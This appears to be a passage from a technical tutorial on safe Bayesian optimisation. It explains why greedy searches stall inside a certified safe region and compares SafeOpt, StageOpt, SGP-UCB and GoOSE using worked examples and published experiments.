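A gradient method moves downhill from its starting point and stops where every direction leads up. *BOATS* (2024), on the control of thermoacoustic systems, criticises extremum-seeking control on these grounds, because it adjusts a system by following the local gradient and is easily trapped in the first minimum. If the loss is a known formula, the solver can evaluate it anywhere, so the failure comes from how it searches. In our example, restarting the solver at 6 would lead it to the better valley at 8 without any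 test on the real system. Evaluating the formula on a fine grid would also reveal that valley.

A stall comes from a lack of information about q, not from a solver error. The solver had to minimise over the interval from 1 to 3, and setting 2 is the global minimum there, so a perfect solver would return it every time. Restarting the search at 6 would mean testing 6 on the real system, and nobody has shown that to be safe.

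Either failure can occur without the other. When q(2) is 6, a gradient method starting at 2 stays there, while a greedy rule with a good solver jumps to 8. The reverse happens with a robot whose loss is its distance from a goal behind a wall that has a gap off to one side. This loss has only one minimum, at the goal, so a gradient method applied to the loss alone would find it. The greedy robot drives to the point of the wall nearest the goal and stays there, because the positions that would reveal the gap are all further from the goal.

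The two failures can also occur together, since many programs use a gradient method to find the lowest loss within the pessimistic set. Using more starting points makes the program more likely to find the true minimum of that set. To get out of a stall, the search has to test a setting that does not have the lowest loss, either to enlarge the safe region in general or to find out whether a particular better setting is safe.

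## Recognising a stuck run, and how often it happens

A stuck run looks like a finished one because the greedy rule keeps choosing the same setting in both. To tell them apart, the operator has to check whether the optimistic set still contains a setting that could be better than the best certified one.

### The gap test

After each update of the bounds, compute two numbers:

- f_pess, the lowest loss in the pessimistic set
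- f_opt, the lowest loss in the optimistic set

If f_pess is no higher than f_opt, the search can stop. Otherwise, further safe exploration could gain at most f_pess − f_opt. Prajapat and colleagues use this comparison as a stopping rule for robots in their work on non-linear systems.

The test works because the optimistic set contains every setting in the reachable safe set, as long as the bounds hold. So f_opt cannot be higher than the benchmark f*, and

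f_pess − f* ≤ f_pess − f_opt.

The version of the optimistic set that the operator uses matters. In the stricter Lipschitz version, each new setting x′ must satisfy u(x) − L·d(x, x′) − ε ≥ 0 for some x already in the set. If the search has learnt q to within ε at every certified setting, then u(x) − ε ≤ l(x) at those settings. Any x′ that passes the condition therefore also satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0, so it is already certified. The optimistic set adds nothing, and the gap closes. Prajapat and colleagues include the margin ε in their work on drones because without it a search could get stuck learning about settings that are only just safe.

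The looser version accepts every x with u(x) ≥ ε. It is easier to compute, but its gap may never close because it can keep distant, unreachable settings.

The example of six settings in a row shows the stricter test at work. As before, L = 1, ε = 0.2 and each test leaves the lower bound 0.2 below the true q. Suppose also that the upper bound at a tested setting equals q and rises by 1 per unit of distance from there. The greedy rule tests settings 0, 1 and 3:

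| After testing setting | Lowest loss, pessimistic set | Lowest loss, optimistic set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last reading rules out settings 4 and 5 at this tolerance, so the search can stop without testing setting 2. Sui and colleagues' stopping rule for SafeOpt would require one more test. Under that rule, the search continues until the uncertainty is at most ε at every expander and every certified setting that might be the best. Setting 2 is still an expander, because its upper bound of 2.1 exceeds its distance of 2 from setting 4, and its uncertainty of 1.0 is above ε. But testing it could not lead to a better setting at this tolerance.

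The gap is only an upper limit on the gain. With ε = 0.05, the same three readings leave settings 4 and 5 in the optimistic set, and the gap is 4. Any safe search could gain at most 1, by certifying setting 4. The rest of the gap comes from setting 5, which no safe search can reach at any tolerance.

Even so, an upper limit helps the operator decide whether to explore. In the example with two valleys, the gap stays at 1 while the greedy rule keeps testing setting 2. With 20 tests left, exploration could lower the total loss by at most 20, before counting the added loss from crossing the ridge. If the gap is smaller than any difference the operator cares about, a stall does no harm.

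### When the loss is also unknown

If the searcher has to learn the loss by testing, the gap test needs confidence bounds on the loss as well. Write l_f(x) and u_f(x) for the lower and upper bounds on f(x). The gap becomes

(lowest u_f(x) in the pessimistic set) − (lowest l_f(x) in the optimistic set).

The first term is the lowest loss the operator can guarantee now, by choosing the certified setting with the lowest upper bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues choose their final setting this way. The second term is the lowest loss still plausible anywhere the search might reach. If all the bounds hold, the chosen setting is worse than the benchmark by at most the gap. Noise usually keeps the gap above zero, so the operator has to choose how small a gap to stop at.

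This gap has two parts. Suppose the best guaranteed loss is 5.2, the lowest plausible loss among certified settings is 4.8, and the lowest plausible loss in the optimistic set is 1.0. The gap is 4.2. Of this, 0.4 comes from uncertainty about the loss within the certified region, and more greedy tests will reduce it. The other 3.8 comes from uncertified settings. If the first part shrinks almost to zero while the second stays the same, the search is refining its loss estimates inside a certified region that it cannot expand.

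A large second part is weak evidence that a better setting exists. Far from the data, a Gaussian process returns to its prior guess with wide bounds, so the lowest plausible loss there mostly reflects how the operator set up the model. The gap is more informative when the operator knows something about the loss in advance, such as a value it cannot go below.

The algorithm in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) makes a similar comparison before every test. It finds the most promising setting in the whole search domain and the most promising one in the safe set. If they are the same, it tests that setting. If they differ, it may instead test the safe setting closest to the more promising one outside the safe set, provided the constraint is more uncertain there than the objective is at the best safe candidate. The comparison covers the whole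 domain, including settings already shown to be unsafe, so a difference between the two settings doesn't prove there is anything left to gain.

### Two logs to keep

Two more numbers, recorded after each test or every few tests, usually explain why a run has stopped improving, which the gap alone does not.

One quantity to log is the size of the pessimistic set, as a number of settings or an area. This size can stay flat for a while even when the run isn't stuck. Sui and colleagues describe how even SafeOpt proceeds in stages, with the safe set staying the same over several tests until the search has enough evidence to certify new settings as safe.

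The other is the largest uncertainty, u(x) − l(x), among the expanders. This number should fall during a flat stretch, because the tests are gathering the evidence needed for the next expansion. If it stays well above ε, the search is testing in the wrong places. In the two-valley example, the certified interval stays at 1 to 3. Setting 3 is an expander, and q(3) could be anything from 0 to 2. Its uncertainty stays at 2 because the rule only tests setting 2.

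Finding the expanders can be slow, but they don't have to be logged after every test. The largest uncertainty on the boundary of the certified region is faster to compute and can be logged instead. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, for non-linear systems, sampling on the boundary is enough for complete exploration under some conditions on the system and the shape of the region.

The gap and the two logs together give the following readings:

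| Gap | Pessimistic set | Uncertainty in q | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Any | Any | No better setting is reachable at tolerance ε | Stop |
| Positive | Growing | Any | Passive expansion is working | Continue |
| Positive | Flat | Above ε at some expanders, but falling | Evidence is building up | Continue |
| Positive | Flat | Above ε at some expanders, and steady | The rule has stalled | Test the expanders, or stop if the gap is too small to matter |
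| Positive | Flat | At most ε at every certified setting | The remaining settings cannot be certified from here | Lower ε, find another seed, or stop |
| Positive | Never larger than the seed | No expanders from the start | The bounds are probably too wide | Check β, the kernel, the noise estimate and L |

The case in the fifth row can occur only with the looser optimistic set, because the gap in the stricter version closes once q is known to within ε at every certified setting. In the six-setting example, the looser set still contains setting 5 after thorough testing of settings 0 to 3, and the gap stays at 4. More tests at the same tolerance would not help, whatever rule is used to choose them.

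The last row describes a run in which even the best plausible reading at the seed would not be enough to certify any neighbour as safe. In the earlier illustration of confidence bounds, with β = 2, a reading of 2 gave a neighbour with a kernel value of 0.5 a lower bound of −0.74, which was too low to certify it. With β = 1, the lower bound would be about 0.12 and the neighbour would qualify. But a smaller β also makes an unsafe test more likely, so the operator needs a reason to believe the narrower bounds are right. An L that is too high or a seed too close to the safety limit has the same effect as wide bounds. Switching from a greedy rule to one that explores would not help in any of these cases.

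Bounds that are too narrow can exclude good settings from the optimistic set, so the gap closes too early and a stalled run appears finished.

### Experiments in which the greedy rule fell behind

Sui and colleagues made the original comparison, running SAFE-UCB, SafeOpt and the unrestricted GP-UCB on the same problems. For the synthetic test, they drew 100 random functions of two parameters from a Gaussian process and tried 100 random safe seeds on each, giving each safe method 10,000 runs of 100 tests. The model used the same Gaussian process that had generated the functions, so it matched them as well as it could. The researchers estimated L from the gradients of several sampled functions.

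Sui and colleagues measured regret as the difference between the benchmark and the best setting tested so far. Averaged over all seeds and functions, SafeOpt had lower regret than SAFE-UCB. They attribute this to runs in which SAFE-UCB got stuck, but say only that it got stuck in "some cases". GP-UCB beat the benchmark by repeatedly testing settings below the safety threshold, which the other two methods did very rarely.

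Average regret doesn't show how often runs stall. If SAFE-UCB's average regret were 0.1 higher, for instance, one run in ten might have ended 1.0 short of the benchmark, or every run might have ended 0.1 short. The difference matters to an operator who gets only one run.

The results in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* are less favourable to the greedy rule. One baseline was the paper's own algorithm, SGP-UCB, without its initial exploration phase, which leaves an optimistic rule confined to the safe set. In every comparison, this baseline's cumulative regret grew almost linearly, rising by about the same amount with each test. The paper attributes this to the baseline's failure to expand the safe set properly. Even with the exploration phase, SGP-UCB performed poorly when the seed contained few settings, because random tests within the seed then revealed too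 little about settings outside it.

In drone simulations, Prajapat and colleagues used a stronger version of the greedy idea, PassiveMaC, as their baseline. PassiveMaC is MaCOpt confined to the pessimistic set, and it is stronger because MaCOpt deliberately explores the objective instead of simply going to the place that looks best.

The researchers used three kinds of environment. In the first, a Gaussian process generated both the density to be covered and the constraint. The second had block-shaped obstacles, which the drones detected by measuring the distance to the nearest one. The third was the gorilla sanctuary, modelled on real nest counts and cloud-cover data. Three drones moved on a grid of about 30 by 30 positions, and each covered everything within five steps. For comparison, the researchers also ran two methods that explore the constraint. The two-stage method mapped the whole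 reachable region before optimising coverage, while SafeMaC explored only where the constraint's value could affect its choice of positions.

PassiveMaC finished early and got stuck in all three environments, while SafeMaC matched the two-stage method's coverage with up to 50% fewer measurements. The pattern also held in nest simulations with 3 to 15 drones and grids from 30 by 30 to 60 by 60 positions.

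PassiveMaC's early finish shows why the stopping rule matters. MaCOpt stops once little uncertainty remains about the density in the areas it plans to cover. If it may plan only within the pessimistic set, it can meet this condition without learning anything about places outside that set. SafeMaC adds a second condition, similar in purpose to the gap test. It also chooses positions using the optimistic set, and it continues as long as those positions would cover any place that might be safe but has not been certified safe.

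### Experiments in which it kept up

On real data, Sui and colleagues found little difference between SAFE-UCB and SafeOpt. In one experiment, they used ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, and counted a recommendation as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. They built the model from one group of users, then ran each algorithm for 300 recommendations to users outside that group, choosing only among films the user had rated.

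Regret quickly fell to zero for SafeOpt, SAFE-UCB and GP-UCB, as expected when ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and several films may share the top rating. SafeOpt reached a slightly larger set of films than SAFE-UCB, and both very rarely recommended an unsafe film. GP-UCB recommended a film below the safety threshold much sooner. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, both safe methods made four acceptable recommendations in a row, starting with *The Empire Strikes Back*. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below the threshold.

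The other experiment used electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats to find electrode positions that produced strong activity in the leg muscles. A weak response counted as unsafe because bad configurations hinder rehabilitation and are often painful. The researchers fitted their model to 351 recorded stimulations with 126 different configurations. SAFE-UCB and SafeOpt both explored a large part of the reachable set safely. Their average responses were very close and clearly better than those of GP-UCB, which soon tested unsafe configurations.

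These results show that greedy sampling can be good enough, but neither experiment was a demanding test for stalls. The film experiment had many equally good answers. For the spinal data, Sui and colleagues report the share of configurations explored and the distribution of responses, but they don't report regret. A stuck rule can still produce a high average response, because it keeps testing a setting that is good but not the best.

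Fiedler and colleagues' results also support the greedy rule. In one-dimensional tests, their greedy method came close to a version with expanders. In a separate comparison of two ways to choose tests within the safe set, SAFE-UCB's formula did slightly better than always testing the most uncertain setting, which is closer to how SafeOpt chooses. So exploration that ignores the loss can also waste tests.

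### Nobody has counted the stalls

None of these experiments has a published count of stuck runs, and the drone study has only averages. Bottero and colleagues give one example of a stall. Prajapat and colleagues warn about the greedy rule in their work on non-linear systems and support the warning with an argument about missing exploration. Their simulations there compare three versions of their own method across 40 runs per task, without a greedy baseline.

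Newer comparisons with a greedy baseline seem hard to find. Two methods from 2026 still divide settings into possible best settings and expanders, as SafeOpt does, and use this division to decide when to stop. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* ends the search when both groups are empty or the budget runs out. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* continues until it can find no new safe settings or no improvement is possible. These rules make it harder to mistake a stalled run for a finished one, but they don't measure how often a greedy search would have stalled on the same problems.

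Stuck runs would be easy to count in a simulation, where the researcher knows q and can compute the reachable safe set exactly, as Sui and colleagues did to measure how much of it each algorithm explored. A run counts as stuck if its final best certified setting is worse than the benchmark by more than a chosen tolerance and a much longer run of the same rule doesn't close the gap. The resulting rate would apply only to similar problems and seeds, since the seed alone can determine the outcome, as in the two-valley example.

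## Enlarging the known safe region on purpose

To avoid stalling, a search has to test some settings to learn about q, even when their loss is high. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues compared with SAFE-UCB, gives these tests the same priority as tests of promising settings. Later methods separate the two kinds of test or restrict where the exploratory tests can be run.

### How SafeOpt chooses a test

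SafeOpt repeats four steps:

1. Compute the pessimistic set.
2. Find the possible optima. These are the certified settings whose lowest plausible loss l_f(x) is no higher than the lowest u_f in the pessimistic set, which is the loss the operator can already guarantee.
3. Find the expanders, where u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some uncertified x′.
4. Test the most uncertain setting among the possible optima and the expanders, then update the bounds.

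When the loss and the constraint have separate models, as in the later work of Berkenkamp and colleagues, a setting's uncertainty is the larger of its two interval widths, u_f(x) − l_f(x) and u(x) − l(x).

In this invented case, settings 0 to 3 are certified, settings 4 and 5 are not, neighbours are one unit apart and L is 1:

| Setting | Loss lies between | q lies between | Possible optimum | Expander | Uncertainty |
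|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 and 10.0 | 1.2 and 1.6 | No | No | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 and 6.4 | 2.1 and 2.4 | Yes | No | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.8 and 5.2 | 1.3 and 1.9 | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| 3 | 7.0 and 8.0 | 0.1 and 1.7 | No | Yes | 1.6 |

SAFE-UCB would test setting 2, which has the lowest plausible loss. SafeOpt tests setting 3, although its loss is certainly worse, because q there might be high enough to certify setting 4. SafeOpt skips setting 0, the most uncertain, because a test there could neither find a better setting nor certify a new one.

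In the example with two valleys, SafeOpt tests setting 1 and settings 3 to 9, in an order that depends on how it breaks ties. The thorough operator ran the same eight tests, so the break-even point is the same.

### Why SafeOpt cannot stall

The proof concerns a stretch of tests during which the pessimistic set stays the same. The bounds only tighten, so settings can drop out of the possible optima and the expanders, but none can join. SafeOpt always tests the most uncertain setting left in these two sets. Each test of a very uncertain setting yields a lot of information, and the total information available is limited, so the uncertainty at every setting left in them must eventually fall to ε or below.

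Suppose the search has reached that point and part of the reachable safe set is still uncertified. Then there must be a certified setting z and an uncertified setting x′ with

q(z) − ε − L·d(z, x′) ≥ 0.

Otherwise no further step from the pessimistic set would be possible, and it would already contain the whole reachable safe set. Since u(z) is at least q(z), z counts as an expander, so its uncertainty is at most ε. Its lower bound l(z) is therefore at least q(z) − ε, which gives

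l(z) − L·d(z, x′) ≥ 0.

This is the condition for certifying x′. So the pessimistic set either grows or already contains everything reachable at tolerance ε.

The greedy rule breaks this argument because it may never test z, which is setting 3 in the two-valley example.

Once the uncertainty at every possible optimum is at most ε, the certified setting with the lowest u_f has a loss within ε of the best certified setting's. So if L is correct and the confidence bounds are valid, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt makes no unsafe test and ends with a setting within ε of the benchmark.

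### How many tests the guarantee needs

Sui and colleagues prove that the recommendation is this good from the first t that satisfies

t / (β_t² γ_t) ≥ C(|R| + 1) / ε².

They write β_t for the square of the multiplier β used here, so the left-hand side in their paper is t/(β_t γ_t). The other terms are as follows:

- γ_t is the most information that any t tests could give about the unknown function. For common kernels it grows more slowly than t, which is why the left-hand side eventually becomes large enough.
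- |R| is the number of settings that a search with exact knowledge of q could reach from the seed. Each stretch of tests certifies at least one new setting, so |R| limits the number of stretches. The extra 1 allows for a last stretch in which there is nothing left to certify.
- ε² means that halving the tolerance at least quadruples the number of tests.
- C = 8/log(1 + 1/σ²) accounts for the noise. It is about 1.7 for a noise variance of 0.01 and 11.5 for a variance of 1.

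The bound is far too loose for planning an experiment. With β = 2, γ_t = 20, 1,000 reachable settings, a noise variance of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it gives a figure of about 14 million tests, while the drone search mentioned earlier took 30. Much of the difference comes from assuming that every stretch certifies only one setting, whereas a real test often certifies many at once. The bound does establish that the search finishes, and a greedy rule has no such guarantee in general.

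In practice, an operator can ignore the formula and rely on SafeOpt's stopping rule, described earlier. SafeOpt does not use the tolerance ε to choose its tests, so the operator can also tighten it during a run.

### Several constraints, separate from the loss

SafeOpt-MC, the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, handles any number of constraints. Each test returns a reading of the loss and of every constraint, and the search chooses the possible optimum or expander with the widest interval for any of these functions. The bound on the number of tests has the same form, except that γ covers every reading, so with one loss and two constraints γ covers 3t readings instead of t.

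Interval widths are not directly comparable between functions with different scales. If the loss varies by hundreds and a constraint by tenths, the widest interval almost always belongs to the loss, so the search does little to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest scaling the data, or scaling the uncertainties by each function's prior variance.

Their drone experiments showed why the constraints need to be separate. They tuned two parameters of a nonlinear controller, a time constant that sets how aggressively the drone corrects its position and a damping ratio that moderates its speed. The loss was the root-mean-square position error over the five seconds after a command to move one metre. When the only constraint was an upper limit on this error, the search moved towards very short time constants, because a fast response reduces the error. Such controllers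 also amplify measurement noise. The drone crashed, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

They then added a second constraint, limiting the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, because rapid rotation is a sign of dangerous oscillation. This left little room, since the manoeuvre is hard to fly below 0.4. The search now tried higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly shorter time constants within the limit, and it finished without violating either constraint. The best setting was near a corner of the safe region, so a search that avoided the boundary would have missed it.

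The safety guarantee covers only the constraints the operator writes down, so the crash does not contradict it. The guarantee against stalling is weaker in these experiments because the researchers certified settings using the Gaussian process alone, and they say it is difficult to prove that this version explores fully.

### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

SafeOpt can switch between expansion and optimisation at every test. StageOpt, the method in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, does all the planned expansion first. In the first stage, it tests the most uncertain expander until the uncertainty at every expander is below ε. In the second stage, it runs an ordinary optimiser inside the certified region. The version with a proof uses SAFE-UCB's formula, so its second stage is a greedy search. Within tolerance ε, this search cannot get stuck, because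 the first stage has already certified every setting a safe search could reach.

Each stage has its own bound, and the one for expansion has the same form as SafeOpt's. In the second stage, the average regret per test falls roughly as 1/√t, apart from factors that depend on γ_t, and the operator can choose a separate tolerance for the loss.

In simulations on a 25 × 25 grid, the researchers drew 30 combinations of loss and constraint functions for each type of problem and ran StageOpt and SafeOpt from 10 seeds, with 100 tests per run. StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast and found a good setting sooner, though the difference was small with a single constraint. StageOpt did better partly because its second stage favours settings with a low plausible loss, while SafeOpt tests whichever possible optimum is most uncertain. The scale of the functions may also have contributed, because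 the constraints varied only a tenth as much as the loss, which draws SafeOpt towards the loss unless the operator rescales the uncertainties.

The same researchers used StageOpt to choose spinal cord stimulation patterns intended to improve the grip of a patient with tetraplegia. They ran 564 trials over ten weeks, each delivering one pattern through a 32-channel electrode. They searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes exhaustively. The method judged effectiveness by comparing successive patterns, so it did not need a numerical score for each one.

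StageOpt tested no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one patient, and the experiment included no other search method for comparison. The model also treated the patient's response to stimulation as constant. If rehabilitation improved the patient's grip over the ten weeks, some of the late gain may have come from recovery instead of better patterns.

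### Exploring only inside the seed

SGP-UCB, from *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, also has two phases, but the first runs T′ random tests, all inside the seed. The second applies SAFE-UCB's rule to a pessimistic set based on the Gaussian process alone. While StageOpt moves outwards by testing newly certified settings, SGP-UCB relies on tests in the seed to provide enough information about q for the model to certify settings far away.

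Over T tests, its cumulative regret is, with high probability, at most

B·T′ + √(C·T·β_T²·γ_T),

where B limits the difference in loss between any two settings. The first term is the cost of the random tests, and the second is the usual regret of an optimistic search. For common kernels, the average regret per test then falls towards zero. The benchmark is stricter than SafeOpt's, because it is the lowest loss at any setting with q(x) ≥ ε, whether or not a chain of Lipschitz certificates connects that setting to the seed.

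The bound holds only if the seed is varied enough to determine the whole constraint function. For example, if q is linear in d parameters and zero at the origin, the seed needs d linearly independent settings. A general quadratic constraint on two parameters has six coefficients, so it needs six suitable settings. The number λ measures the seed's variety. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the seed, where φ(x) lists the model's terms at x. If the seed leaves any combination of coefficients undetermined, λ is zero and there is no guarantee.

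The random phase must also be long enough. For a constraint with a finite number m of coefficients, T′ must be at least the larger of

8σ²β_T² / (λε²) and (8/λ)·log(m/δ).

If the seed settings are tightly clustered, λ is small and the phase is long. With a linear constraint and seed settings scattered around the origin, halving their spread divides λ by four and so quadruples T′.

A Gaussian kernel, the usual choice for smooth functions, has infinitely many coefficients. The proof approximates it using finitely many, and the seed then needs on the order of (d + log(T/ε))^d settings. For the paper's simulations, which had two parameters, 500 tests and ε = 0.01, this is about 160 settings, ignoring the constant factor. The simulations offered only 100 settings, so they provide little evidence about whether the theory holds.

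The results nevertheless show how much SGP-UCB depends on the seed. It had lower regret than StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC with 21 to 25 seed settings, but StageOpt did better on average with 11 to 20, and the poor results mentioned earlier came from seeds of 10 or fewer. SGP-UCB therefore won only when the operator already knew that more than a fifth of the options were safe. The benchmark also favoured SGP-UCB, because it could include settings that the other two methods could not reach through Lipschitz certificates.

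### Choosing between interleaving and staging

SafeOpt interleaves expansion with optimisation, which makes a difference mainly when the loss is unknown. In the two-valley example the operator knows the loss, so SafeOpt and StageOpt would run the same eight tests.

When the loss is unknown, the choice between a staged and an interleaved search depends partly on the budget. If a staged run ends during expansion, the operator has a large certified region but may know little about the best setting inside it. An interleaved search is better when the trial could end at any time. Its advantage is limited, though, because the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the certified region at first, so SafeOpt-MC also spends almost all its early tests on expansion.

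The operator of a staged search with a fixed budget has to decide when to switch from expanding the safe region to optimising within it. The StageOpt simulations ended expansion when the safe region had not grown for 10 tests, or after 80 of the 100 tests. The SGP-UCB comparison waited for 20 tests without growth and capped the first phase at 100 of 500 tests. Such rules are convenient, but they can end expansion during a temporary pause in growth, and the second stage is then a greedy search that can stall. The operator can avoid this by logging the uncertainty at the expanders, as recommended earlier.

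Staging has a clear advantage when safety and loss need different measurements. For example, a patient can say within minutes whether a stimulus is comfortable, but its effect on movement may take much longer to assess, so the first stage can measure only comfort. Staging also avoids the problem of units, because it never compares an interval for the loss with one for a constraint.

Neither approach suits someone who cannot tolerate poor early tests. StageOpt ignores the loss during expansion, and SafeOpt tests an uncertain expander however high its loss. The SGP-UCB paper argues in an appendix that always testing the most uncertain setting limits cumulative regret poorly, although it is a good way to learn a function. In its example, which has a linear loss, this rule keeps cycling through the same few directions, so regret grows with every test. The example is somewhat unfair to SafeOpt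 because it applies the rule to the entire safe set, whereas SafeOpt would exclude settings that could neither be optimal nor expand the set. But SafeOpt can still keep returning to expanders with a high loss. An operator who will keep using the system should therefore stop the search once it meets the tolerance and stay at the recommended setting. A staged search reduces its average regret without this intervention, because the second stage concentrates on good settings and the regret from the first is averaged over more and more tests.

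### Does mapping the safe region waste tests?

One objection to this exploration is that the operator wants one good setting, and most of the safe region is irrelevant to finding it. Berkenkamp and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier approach that tests the most uncertain setting in the safe set, which means learning the whole function. SafeOpt avoids some of these unnecessary tests by skipping settings that are neither possible optima nor expanders, but it still expands in every direction, including those that lead only to worse settings. In the two-valley example, the tests at 1 and 9 did not help find setting 8.

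The waste grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose each test certifies everything within one unit, and the best setting is 10 units from the seed. A search that heads straight there needs about 10 tests. With two parameters, certifying the whole disc of radius 10 around the seed takes at least 100 tests, because the disc has 100 times the area one test certifies. With three parameters, certifying the ball of the same radius takes at least 1,000 tests, and with six parameters it takes at least a million. A Gaussian process can reduce these numbers by certifying more distant settings, but a full map still soon becomes impractical as parameters are added.

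SafeMaC's results in the drone simulations described earlier support the objection. The objection is strongest when the operator knows the loss and can see which uncertified settings are worth reaching. If the loss is unknown, the operator often cannot tell that a direction is irrelevant until the search has explored it. A full map is also more useful when several tasks share it.

Berkenkamp and colleagues reused search results in this way. They first tuned the drone to follow a one-metre-radius circle at one metre per second, keeping the position error below 0.2 metres and the angular velocity below 0.5 radians per second. They then added speed to the model as a context, a variable that affects the results but that the search does not choose. The kernel treated flights at similar speeds as related, so they could use data from slow flights to certify some controllers for slightly faster ones.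 By repeatedly moving to the highest speed with a certified controller, they reached 1.8 metres per second. The best controllers at that speed were less aggressive than those at the original speed, so keeping the original controller would not have been enough.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, from Ericsson Research in February 2026, extends this idea to data from other systems. Its method, CoSBO, tunes the tilt or beamwidth of a mobile-network antenna while keeping enough users connected. Each test in a live network can take a day, so avoiding even a few matters. To tune the tilt of a new antenna, CoSBO first finds the existing antenna whose performance responds most similarly to changes in beamwidth. It adds 10 data points from that antenna's tilt model, gives them less weight than direct readings, then runs SafeOpt-MC.

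In simulations of 15 networks, with 10 starting points each, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven tests earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which would be a week in a live network. The two methods differed little for beamwidth. Even with data deliberately borrowed from the least similar antenna, CoSBO performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC, so poor data did not slow the search.

Safety is a more serious concern than speed, because borrowed data can lead the algorithm to treat settings as safe that nobody has tested on the new antenna. The proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues covers contexts, but only if the kernel correctly describes how the functions in different contexts relate. Two antennas that respond similarly to beamwidth may still lose coverage at different tilts. The Ericsson researchers propose requiring a minimum correlation before borrowing data, but leave this to future work. They also scaled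 each function using its true minimum and maximum, which they knew from the simulator. In a live network, the operator would have to estimate both.

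## Exploring only where the best setting may lie

SafeOpt and StageOpt expand the certified region in every direction, which wastes tests on areas that cannot contain the best setting. GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), a method by Turchetta and colleagues, avoids much of this waste. It chooses a target greedily from the optimistic set rather than the certified region, so the target may turn out to be unsafe. It then tests only certified settings that could help show whether the target is safe.

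### How GoOSE works

GoOSE is an add-on for an ordinary optimiser with no safety rule of its own, such as GP-UCB. It works as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes a target, which is the setting it would test next if the whole optimistic set were safe. When the loss is known, this is the setting with the lowest loss in that set.
2. If the target is certified, GoOSE tests it and asks for a new one.
3. If not, GoOSE gives each uncertified setting in the optimistic set a priority, which is higher for settings that are more useful for reaching the target.
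4. It finds the highest-priority setting x′ that a single test could certify. This requires a certified x with uncertainty above ε and u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. If several certified settings qualify, it tests the most uncertain one.
5. It updates both sets. If the target is now certified, GoOSE tests it. If the target has dropped out of the optimistic set, the optimiser proposes another. Otherwise GoOSE returns to step 3.

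The operator chooses how to set the priorities. Turchetta and colleagues suggest linking settings in a graph and giving each link a weight, such as the distance between its ends. A setting has a higher priority if it has a shorter path to the target, measured by total weight. The path must stay inside the optimistic set, so it changes when the search rules out settings along it. A robot whose goal is behind a wall would test one stretch of the wall, rule it out and then look for a way round. If all priorities are equal, GoOSE tests the most uncertain expander, much like the first stage of StageOpt.

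The example of six settings in a row shows how GoOSE rejects a target. As before, the loss is known, ε is 0.2 and L is 1. The target is setting 5, which has the lowest loss.

| Setting tested | Bounds on q there | Certified afterwards | Optimistic set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 to 5 |
| 1 | 2.1 to 2.3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
| 3 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |

The third test rules out settings 4 and 5, because any chain of certificates to setting 5 would have to start from a larger margin than the certified settings can have. The new target is setting 3, which is already certified, so the search ends. The greedy rule makes the same three tests here, but only because the loss falls in the direction of setting 5. In the two-valley example, where the greedy rule gets stuck at setting 2, GoOSE targets setting 8 and moves straight to it, without the tests at settings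 1 and 9 that SafeOpt makes.

### Why every target leads to progress

GoOSE always has a useful test to run while the target is undecided. If the target is in the optimistic set, a chain of plausible certificates leads to it from the certified region. Let z be the last certified setting on that chain and x′ the next setting, so that

u(z) − L·d(z, x′) − ε ≥ 0.

As in the proof for SafeOpt, GoOSE would already have certified x′ from z if the uncertainty at z were at most ε. So the uncertainty there must be above ε, and z is an expander that GoOSE can test. These tests must end, because GoOSE stops testing a setting for safety once the uncertainty about q there is at most ε. GoOSE eventually either certifies the target or removes it from the optimistic set.

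Removing a target shrinks the set from which the optimiser can choose, and the optimiser never proposes that target again. Certifying it lets the operator measure the loss at a setting that is either good or poorly understood. To see why, suppose GP-UCB chose the target x*, which has the lowest l_f in the optimistic set. That set also contains the best reachable setting, whose loss is f*, so l_f(x*) cannot be higher than f*. Therefore

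f(x*) − f* ≤ u_f(x*) − l_f(x*).

If the target has high regret, its loss must be very uncertain, and the test reduces that uncertainty. SAFE-UCB lacks this guarantee because the best reachable setting may be outside the pessimistic set from which it chooses its tests.

### The worst case

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, GoOSE makes no unsafe test and needs at most t tests of the constraint, where t is the smallest number satisfying

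t / (β_t² γ_t) ≥ C|R| / ε².

This is almost the same as SafeOpt's bound, which has |R| + 1 in place of |R|, and it is just as loose. The two are not quite comparable, because GoOSE's bound doesn't include the optimiser's tests of certified targets.

The proof counts how often GoOSE can test each setting. After m tests at one setting, the uncertainty there is at most

√(C β_t² γ_t / m).

This falls to ε after about Cβ_t²γ_t/ε² tests, and GoOSE then stops testing that setting for safety. At most |R| settings ever become certified, so multiplying the two numbers gives the bound. The bound holds for any choice of priorities because it doesn't depend on the order of the tests. Bad priorities can waste tests, but even in the worst case GoOSE needs no more tests than the bound for learning q throughout the reachable region.

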